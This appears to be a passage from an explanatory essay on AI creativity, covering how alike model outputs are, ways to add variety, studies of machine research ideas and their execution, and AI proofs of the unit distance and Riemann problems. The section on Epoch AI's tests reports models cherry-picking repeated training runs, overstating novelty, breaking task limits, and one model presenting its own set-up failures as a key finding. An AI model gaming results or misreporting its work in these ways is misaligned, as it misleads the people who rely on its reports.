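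Jiang and colleagues found similar results with 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They ran each request 50 times on each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

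These similarity figures are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues mentioned that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggests.

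Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Testing this requires human answers to the same request, which have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to hire people online, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

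Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using answers that volunteers had already written for a public dataset. They compared these with answers from 23 open models to 390 requests in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between different people, 0.750 between different models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

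The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones, which can affect similarity. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between people and a single model. Davey and colleagues report this check only for repeated answers from one model, so the evidence that different models' answers are more alike than different people's is somewhat weaker.

### A million poems

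Repetition in a model's writing can become obvious when many of its poems are compared. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. About one in six poems by the Ministral models began with "in twilight's hush".

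The models could produce far more words and rhymes than they normally used. Each produced between about 9,800 and 20,000 different rhyming pairs, but the most common 1% of those pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of the rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems. A larger one would contain many more rare rhymes, which would raise the share held by the most common 1%. Each model family also has its own favourite words, which complicates the idea that all models are converging.

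### Getting more variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it has limited effect. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) explains that if nearly all of a model's probability is on one response, repeated sampling will keep returning it. Asking one model a hundred times is therefore not like asking a hundred people, whose opinions differ. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), researchers had models write metaphors in the role of particular human writers. Variety rose with temperature, then levelled off below that of the least varied human group. The simulated writing came close to human variety only when it became less fluent.

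Asking models to be creative helps somewhat. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be novel and bold and promised them $200 for the highest score, variability on the Alternative Uses Test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas remained similar overall and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

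*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several answers at once and a probability for each. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give its usual joke, but if the user asks for five, it has to write some others as well. A program can then pick one of the five according to their probabilities.

Developers can also change the training, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep good but rare answers in the training data or reward novelty directly. Albalak and colleagues argue that rewarding novelty has a built-in problem, which they call the creative paradox. A model rewarded for an original answer becomes more likely to repeat it, so the answer stops being original.

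Their alternative, creative priming, uses two models. A priming model writes a short hint for each request, and a second model, whose weights stay fixed, writes the answer. Training rewards hints when the resulting answers are good and differ both from the second model's usual answers and from each other. For a request to describe a time traveller's first impression of a new era, one hint was to focus on an object that should not exist there. The answer described an obsidian tablet with glowing metal strands in its cracks.

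Albalak and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 100 requests and counted the different ideas among those that met their standards for quality and originality. Creative priming produced an average of 22.8 such ideas per request. Two methods that directly reward the answering model produced 16.4 and 7.6, and an untrained priming model produced 4.5.

The trained priming model also worked with commercial models that weren't used in its training. Without hints, 64 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained an average of 2.8 distinct ideas. With hints, they contained 28.5, and the average quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3 out of 100. However, another language model scored the quality, and the researchers did not compare the answers with people's. The method also needs extra computing, and it can't supply knowledge that the answering model lacks.

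### Better answers but fewer ideas

Someone who wants one idea for a birthday present loses little if strangers get the same suggestion. But a large group trying to solve a hard problem needs only one of its ideas to work, and repeated ideas don't improve its chances.

Suppose 64 people each propose a different solution, and each solution independently has a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or 96%. Now suppose each of a model's ideas has a 10% chance of working, and all 64 people submit the model's answers instead of their own. If those answers contain only three distinct ideas, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did without hints, the chance falls to $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. These success rates are invented, and real people would repeat some of each other's ideas, but the example shows how everyone's answer can improve while the group becomes less likely to solve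 the problem. With 28 distinct ideas, about as many as creative priming produced, the chance would be 95%.

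## Whether machine research ideas are new and survive being tried

Creativity tests end once someone has scored the idea. For example, nobody builds the car with capsules of brine in its paint to find out whether they would seal a scratch. Research ideas are a harder test because people can search the literature to check whether anyone has had the idea before, then run experiments to see if it works. Few studies do either, since a proper search requires an expert and carrying out a research project takes weeks.

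### How experts rated the ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-processing researchers to write one research idea each. Every idea concerned prompting, the wording of requests to language models, because such projects need little computing power. The writers spent 5.5 hours on average.

The machine ideas came from a program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each of seven topics, the program looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament in which the model picked the better of two proposals. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas with an instruction not to repeat them.

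A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the rewritten machine ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Finally, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where each came from.

| | Human ideas | Machine ideas, ranked by the model | Machine ideas, picked by a person |
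|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machines' lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three of the researchers' tests. The differences in feasibility were small enough to be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The experiment therefore compared fairly typical human ideas with machine ideas chosen as the best of several thousand.

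The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the second half agreed with the first about which ideas were best and worst. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers of finished papers at two AI conferences reached 66% and 72% on a similar measure. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and were almost unrelated to feasibility (0.10), so an idea could score well even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out.

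### What happened when researchers carried them out

For the second stage, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. The researchers chose their topics but received ideas at random, 19 from people and 24 from the model. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or the model had proposed each idea.

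| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The second panel may have been stricter than the first, but that would have lowered both groups' scores, so the useful figure is the difference between the two drops. For effectiveness, scores fell by 1.88 points for the machine ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas, a difference of 1.83. The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures.

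Human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but these gaps could be due to chance if the analysis counts each idea once. The experiment is good evidence that the machine ideas lost their lead, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better. If the scores of executed ideas vary about as much as scores did in the first stage, an experiment would need roughly 80 ideas from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.56 points in the overall score. At 103 hours per idea, that is more than 16,000 hours of work.

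This is partly because the first reviewers had to imagine the results. One wrote that a machine idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments, reviewers saw that a method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" hardly beat a simple request for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements, which the first panel had mostly overlooked.

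Some machine proposals also called for studies that were impractical to run. One planned to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a first-stage reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a second-stage reviewer marked it down for that. In all, researchers replaced the human evaluation in six machine ideas and no human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the main result, so these changes explain only a small part of the drop.

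The people who carried out the machine ideas spent an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for the human ideas, which could have put the machine ideas at a disadvantage. However, reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original proposal. A more serious limit is that all the ideas were about prompting, so the result may not carry over to fields with longer or more expensive experiments.

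### Old ideas under new names

Machine ideas scored about a point lower for novelty once reviewers saw the finished work, but novelty scores depend on which earlier papers a reviewer remembers. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that machine-written documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The experts counted a document as plagiarised if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, or if it took a significant part of the method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors and adjusted the experts' scores according to their replies.

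| Documents | Number examined | Plagiarism confirmed by source authors |
|---|---|---|
| New proposals from Si and colleagues' program | 36 | 7 |
| Proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples | 4 | 2 |
| Papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 12 (24%) |

The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where the source's authors could not be reached. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

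One published example, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper on measuring how sure a language model is of its answers. The proposal's "resonance graph" was the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", and the other steps also corresponded. The paper's authors confirmed the match, which the reviewers in the first experiment had missed.

Ordinary reviewers miss such matches because they are rating proposals rather than searching for their sources. In the first experiment, they spent about half an hour on each review and also had to judge feasibility and likely effectiveness. Of the 298 reviews, 80 linked to earlier papers as evidence that an idea was not new. But a search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to find a paper that never uses the term. The reviewer has to recognise the method despite the new vocabulary, which is easiest for someone who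 already knows the paper.

Gupta and Pruthi did not give the experts any proposals written by people, so nobody knows how the 24% figure compares with the share of human proposals that would match earlier work under the same scrutiny. Telling experts to presume plagiarism could also have led them to exaggerate similarities. In four cases, the researchers whose work had been matched lowered the expert's score by two or more points, although the confirmed figures account for this. A match does not prove that the model copied, but it does mean the idea is not new to the world.

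Automatic checks did badly even on an easier task. Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether two models could detect the plagiarism.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

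The models could usually recognise a copy when shown the original, so the hard part is finding the original. Neither the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin nor the literature search system OpenScholar found any of the sources for a sample of 36 proposals. Si and colleagues' program already checked its proposals using a literature search, but this removed only about 1% of them.

Automatic reviewing is unlikely to fill this gap on its own. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models concentrate on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

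### Ideas from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four smaller open models to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each idea started from five recent papers. The models were asked for novel ideas in each of five set-ups, which ranged from a single request to a tournament of competing hypotheses.

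Tang and Yang used embeddings to compare the machine ideas with human papers. The average distance between machine ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. The machine ideas were more alike in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. They were also closer to the five starting papers (an average distance of 0.322) than were later human papers that cited at least one of those five (0.410). Among the models, GPT-5.4 produced the ideas that were most similar to one another and closest to the starting papers.

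Part of the second gap may come from the set-up, because a human paper can cite one of the five papers in passing and be about something else, while the machines had to start from all five.

Pushing harder for novelty produced ideas that were further from existing work but overlapped less with what researchers did next. A single plain request produced ideas at a distance of 0.265 from the starting papers, and these covered 33% of the field's most common keywords in the following year. A set-up that asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before" produced ideas at a distance of 0.382, almost as far as the human ones, but these covered only 25% of the keywords, compared with about 38% for human follow-on papers. Lower coverage does not necessarily mean the ideas were worse, because a good idea may be one that nobody else pursued.

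### From an idea to a finished paper

Systems that write whole papers also need a way to choose which ideas to pursue. When Si and colleagues tested automatic judges against the experts' scores, the best judge separated good ideas from bad ones 53% of the time. The reviewing program from The AI Scientist did so 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

People often help choose which ideas an AI system pursues or which of its papers to submit. The system described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* was meant to take an idea from conception to publication with as much autonomy as possible. It had six specialised agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out steps of a task, and a separate coding program that ran the experiments and wrote the papers. But its developers chose the more than 135 papers it started from and consulted those papers' authors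 about feasibility. Developers have also sent machine-written papers to peer review, but Si and colleagues describe these as cherry-picked. An acceptance is hard to interpret unless the developer reports how many papers the system wrote and who chose the one to submit.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI left a whole research project to each of two models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and had to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

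Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain. That figure falls to 15% after adjusting for slower training and excluding changes that broke the task's limits. Sol seems to have derived its method from earlier ones. Both write-ups overstated how new the methods were.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good results. This can make a useless method look effective through luck alone. If scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. Fable 5 described its repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well.

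Two newer models were probably trained on the human paper, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning the source. These models therefore also had difficulty carrying out a known idea. However, the comparison is demanding because it sets each model's attempt against a single published success. Many researchers with the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good, and the test does not measure how many.

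Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

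The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of model capabilities. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a serious weakness in a system that has to choose among its own ideas, though it matters less in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a wrong answer.

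### How to judge a claimed new idea

These experiments suggest a procedure for testing whether a system has good new ideas:

1. Write down the ideas before anyone tests them, and record how many the system produced and who selected them. Collect human ideas on the same topics, with the same time limit or a stated difference.
2. Ask specialists to look for precedents in both sets without telling them which is which. They should restate each method in ordinary technical terms before searching, and ask the authors of the closest earlier paper whether the match is real.
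3. Rewrite the surviving ideas in one style and have several experts rate them blind. Keep the scores for novelty and feasibility separate.
4. Assign ideas from both sources at random to people or programs that will carry them out with equal budgets. Fix the measure of success in advance, give the older method as many runs as the new one, and report every attempt.
5. Have new reviewers rate the results blind, and compare how far the scores of human and machine ideas have moved.

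## What was original in the mathematics and science AI produced in 2026

Researchers took about 100 hours to find out whether a single idea about prompting worked. Mathematical ideas are easier to test, because a correct proof shows that they work, but people can still argue about how new the ideas were and who supplied them. AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026. For two of these, the unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have described what existed before, what the model added and what people did.

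### Erdős's grid

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row, each 1 from the next, give $n-1$ pairs. A square grid gives about $2n$, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős got more pairs from the same grid by choosing a longer distance. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, a typical point has four others at distance 1 but eight at distance √5, because moving 1 step one way and 2 steps the other covers a distance of √(1² + 2²) = √5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these distances into 1. Good distances to choose are square roots of products of primes such as 5, 13 and 17, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each additional prime doubles the number of neighbours at the chosen distance.

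| Distance in the grid | Neighbours at that distance | Pairs in a very large grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 2n |
| √5 | 8 | about 4n |
| √65 = √(5 × 13) | 16 | about 8n |
| √1,105 = √(5 × 13 × 17) | 32 | about 16n |

A longer distance needs a larger grid, because points near the edge lack some of their neighbours. With the best balance, the number of pairs is about

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

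for some constant $C$. Since $\log\log n$ grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 for every arrangement of points. The best upper limit that anyone has proved for the exponent is 4/3, which dates from 1984.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The advantage over the grid appears only for enormous numbers of points, so nobody could have found this counterexample by plotting points on a computer. If $C$ were 0.7, for example, the grid's exponent would stay above 1.014 until $n$ had about $2 \times 10^{21}$ digits.

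### Fixing the primes and letting the number field grow

Mathematicians can treat the points of Erdős's grid as Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The prime 5 splits into two factors in this system, $(2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing one factor by the other gives $(3+4i)/5$, a number whose distance from zero is 1. Each additional prime that splits like this doubles the number of neighbours, because it adds a choice between two factors.

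The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system that extends the ordinary fractions with solutions of equations such as $x^2 = -1$. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to describe one of its members. It is 2 for numbers like $a + bi$, and adding √5 raises it to 4. Erdős used more and more primes in a single field, whereas OpenAI's model used fields of higher and higher degree with the same primes.

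The reason this works appears in Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a shorter version of the proof with comments by nine mathematicians. In a suitable field of degree $2f$, a single prime splits into $f$ pairs of factors. Each pair offers a separate choice, so the number of field members at distance 1 from zero grows exponentially with $f$. The number of points grows exponentially too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the construction gives $1{,}000^f$ points and $2{,}000^f$ pairs. The exponent is then

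$$\frac{\log 2000^f}{\log 1000^f} = \frac{f \log 2000}{f \log 1000} \approx 1.10$$

Because $f$ cancels, the exponent stays at 1.10 as the number of points grows, whereas Erdős's falls towards 1. The real exponent is much closer to 1, exceeding it by about $6 \times 10^{-38}$ in the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, but that is still enough to refute the conjecture.

Two other quantities could cancel the gain as the degree rises. One measures how badly unique factorisation fails in the field, and the other measures how thinly its whole numbers are spread. An infinite "tower" of fields, each containing the one before, limits both. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that such towers exist. Plotting a single coordinate of each high-dimensional point then gives the arrangement in the plane.

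### What existed and what people added

Almost every part of the proof was already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used an argument like the one that produces the members at distance 1, but for a different problem. In 2021 Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. Coding theorists have used infinite towers since the 1980s, but for problems that are already high-dimensional. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit for a question about points on a flat surface. In Boden's terms this looks mainly like combinational creativity, though one could also call it exploration, since it changes a setting that Erdős had kept fixed.

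OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems for testing the model. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. It produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the write-up. Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof and simplified it. For example, the model's version needed many primes to split, and Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough.

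### Nine mathematicians' verdicts

Arul Shankar gave one of the most favourable assessments, concluding that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He had read the model's chain of thought, the working it wrote before its answer. Most of it was spent looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. The model went quickly through many ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Noga Alon called the result an outstanding achievement, and Daniel Litt said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

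Thomas Bloom was also impressed, but less so after he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's grid. In Alon and colleagues, he explains that people had missed it because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

1. Spend significant time on the problem.
2. Try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it.
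3. Expect other number fields to be worth exploring at length.
4. Know enough about towers of fields to see that existing theory could finish the job.

Sawin explains why the third condition was so hard to meet. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to replace the Gaussian integers with one other field and, as he did, take more and more primes. This gives nearly the same bound as Erdős's grid, whichever field one picks. Someone who tried a few fields would therefore have concluded that the choice made no difference.

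Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample himself, using fields whose degree stayed below a limit. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but this is complicated and often doesn't work. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep going when the work is difficult "without getting overwhelmed". He also warns that people are tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

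Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who commented on the proof could have found a counterexample themselves if they had got together a month earlier, looked specifically for one and spent as much time on it as they later spent on the model's proof. She adds that without the model's proof they would have had no particular reason to do so. Nobody can test her claim now that the experts have seen the answer. The experts in her scenario also already know to look for a counterexample, which is a large part of the solution.

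Wood also noted that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, and that a successful result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. Victor Wang pointed to precedents for using objects of ever higher degree. He asked whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI to use their papers, as the chain of thought suggests it did. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, said that nothing fundamentally new had been invented.

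Bubeck's remark is compatible with Shankar's praise, because a new use of known tools can be ingenious. If originality required every tool to be new, most mathematical papers would not be original. The experts disagree about how far the idea was from what people already knew, and the ninth of them, Timothy Gowers, suggested a way to measure that.

### Measuring difficulty by the length of a hint

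Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that studies automatic theorem proving. The group's informal idea is that a proof is difficult if experts would need long hints to reconstruct it. One can measure the length in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. But an expert could do without a hint of $k$ bits by trying all $2^k$ possible hints of that length. Gowers therefore suggests a measure that is roughly

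$$2^k + t$$

where $t$ is the time it takes to reconstruct the proof with the hint. A 10-bit hint adds 1,024 to the difficulty and a 20-bit hint adds about a million, so a longer hint makes the proof count as easier only if it saves enough time.

For the unit distance proof, Alon and colleagues include three hints that Gowers sets out:

- Look for a counterexample.
- Generalise the best construction that people already know.
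- Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes small.

Gowers imagines a book of hints in which the most useful general ones have the shortest codes. "Look for a counterexample" and "look for a proof" might then take one bit each. Suppose the other two hints take 4 and 12 bits, which are invented figures. Adding one bit for the general hint gives 17 bits, and $2^{17}$ is 131,072.

Counting the first hint as 1 bit understates its value, because the advice was surprising. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A standard way to allow for surprise is to count a hint as $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that experts gave to what it suggests. If they gave a counterexample a 5% chance, the first hint counts as about 4.3 bits. The total rises to about 20.3 bits, and $2^k$ becomes about 1.3 million,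 ten times as large as before. Without this adjustment, a proof could count as easy just because its main idea takes few words to state.

The hints for this proof seem fairly short to Gowers, even allowing for surprise. He guesses that an expert would have needed much longer ones to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which introduced unexpected tools. The third hint came from Sawin, who thought that completing the proof would probably be more than an exercise even with that hint. Gowers would still have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

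The measure also shows how a computer could succeed without much insight. A system that can try a million approaches doesn't need a 20-bit hint, but a person who can try only ten a year does. An idea that looks like a leap to the person may be one of the system's many routine attempts.

### Searching widely or choosing well

By August 2026, OpenAI's models had solved ten more major problems. One concerned sets of points in which every pair is joined by a coloured line. With two colours, any six points must contain a triangle of a single colour. A model proved that the number of points needed to force such a triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.

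In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) notes that nearly all of the models' most famous results were examples or counterexamples. He thinks this is better explained by the wide range of mathematics they can draw on and the many failed attempts they can make than by a special talent for such problems. Experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then realised that the approach was not very novel and that a person could have found it with the right small hint.

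Gowers thinks models may still lack a "nose" for whether an approach is making progress. The possible lines of a proof multiply quickly with each step, and good mathematicians abandon most of them early. If each step offers ten options, a six-step search has a million endings and a twenty-step search has $10^{20}$, too many for any computer to try. When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often replied that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. That sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress.

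He also said that one sign that models had reached human level on a much wider class of problems would be that they started proving theorems with methods that are new, surprising and hard to find by accident, but seem beautiful and natural in hindsight. His example was the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The method was unlike anything he had considered, and other mathematicians rushed to understand and use it.

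### The Riemann hypothesis

Three months later, a result appeared that can be checked against this sign. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859 and which is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates that number by only 38,263. For primes up to any number x, the hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much larger than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

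Riemann expressed this in terms of the zeta function, whose important zeros should all lie on a single line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of this claim. By November, AI had proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). That limits the error only to about $x^{7/8}$, which is 32 billion when $x$ is a trillion.

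On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version. He released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed the proof by the next day.

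The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than the unit distance result in one respect, because people had singled out the problem long before AI solved it. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the one it solved may have suited it unusually well. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that no such selection could explain a success on the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

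### What Alpöge steered and what Claude suggested

The model was less autonomous here than in the unit distance case. Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student. By his account, he also planned to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the whole numbers. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

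The simpler setting was number systems built from polynomials, where mathematicians proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis decades ago. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution of a problem is a tenfold zero of that polynomial, the problem has at most 10 solutions. Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because mathematicians detect them by differentiating, and it isn't clear what differentiating a whole number would mean.

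Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with theta lifts, an established procedure that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. New ideas from the simpler setting led them to apply lifts in a chain. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or about a million for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, but he added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

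He has also said that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics and relied on Claude for it. His statement that Claude did what he could not is therefore credible, though he works for the company that makes Claude and wrote his account only days later. A full record of the conversations would show more exactly who proposed what.

The division of labour can be described as an exchange of hints. Alpöge's choice of the simpler setting and of the analogy with it were hints to Claude, probably long and valuable ones, and Claude's hint to him was the length of the chain. Other AI work also contributed. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. Claude therefore did more than fill in the details of a human plan, but it did not find the proof alone.

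### What people have understood so far

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, describes the proof in three stages. First, the chains of theta lifts and other tools from number theory give an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The second stage uses calculus to show that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually break this limit. Finally, a known symmetry of the zeros rules out any on the left. The last two stages use well-understood methods, so the hard part is proving the upper limit.

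In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes how he checked the proof and tried to explain it. All 175,187 files passed, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written by other people independently of Lean's own, also found no errors. He used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but it reduces the upper limit to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them.

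Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) followed on 2 December with a short derivation based on this work, but it too leaves out the hardest number-theoretic bound. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

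### Whether the proof meets Gowers's test

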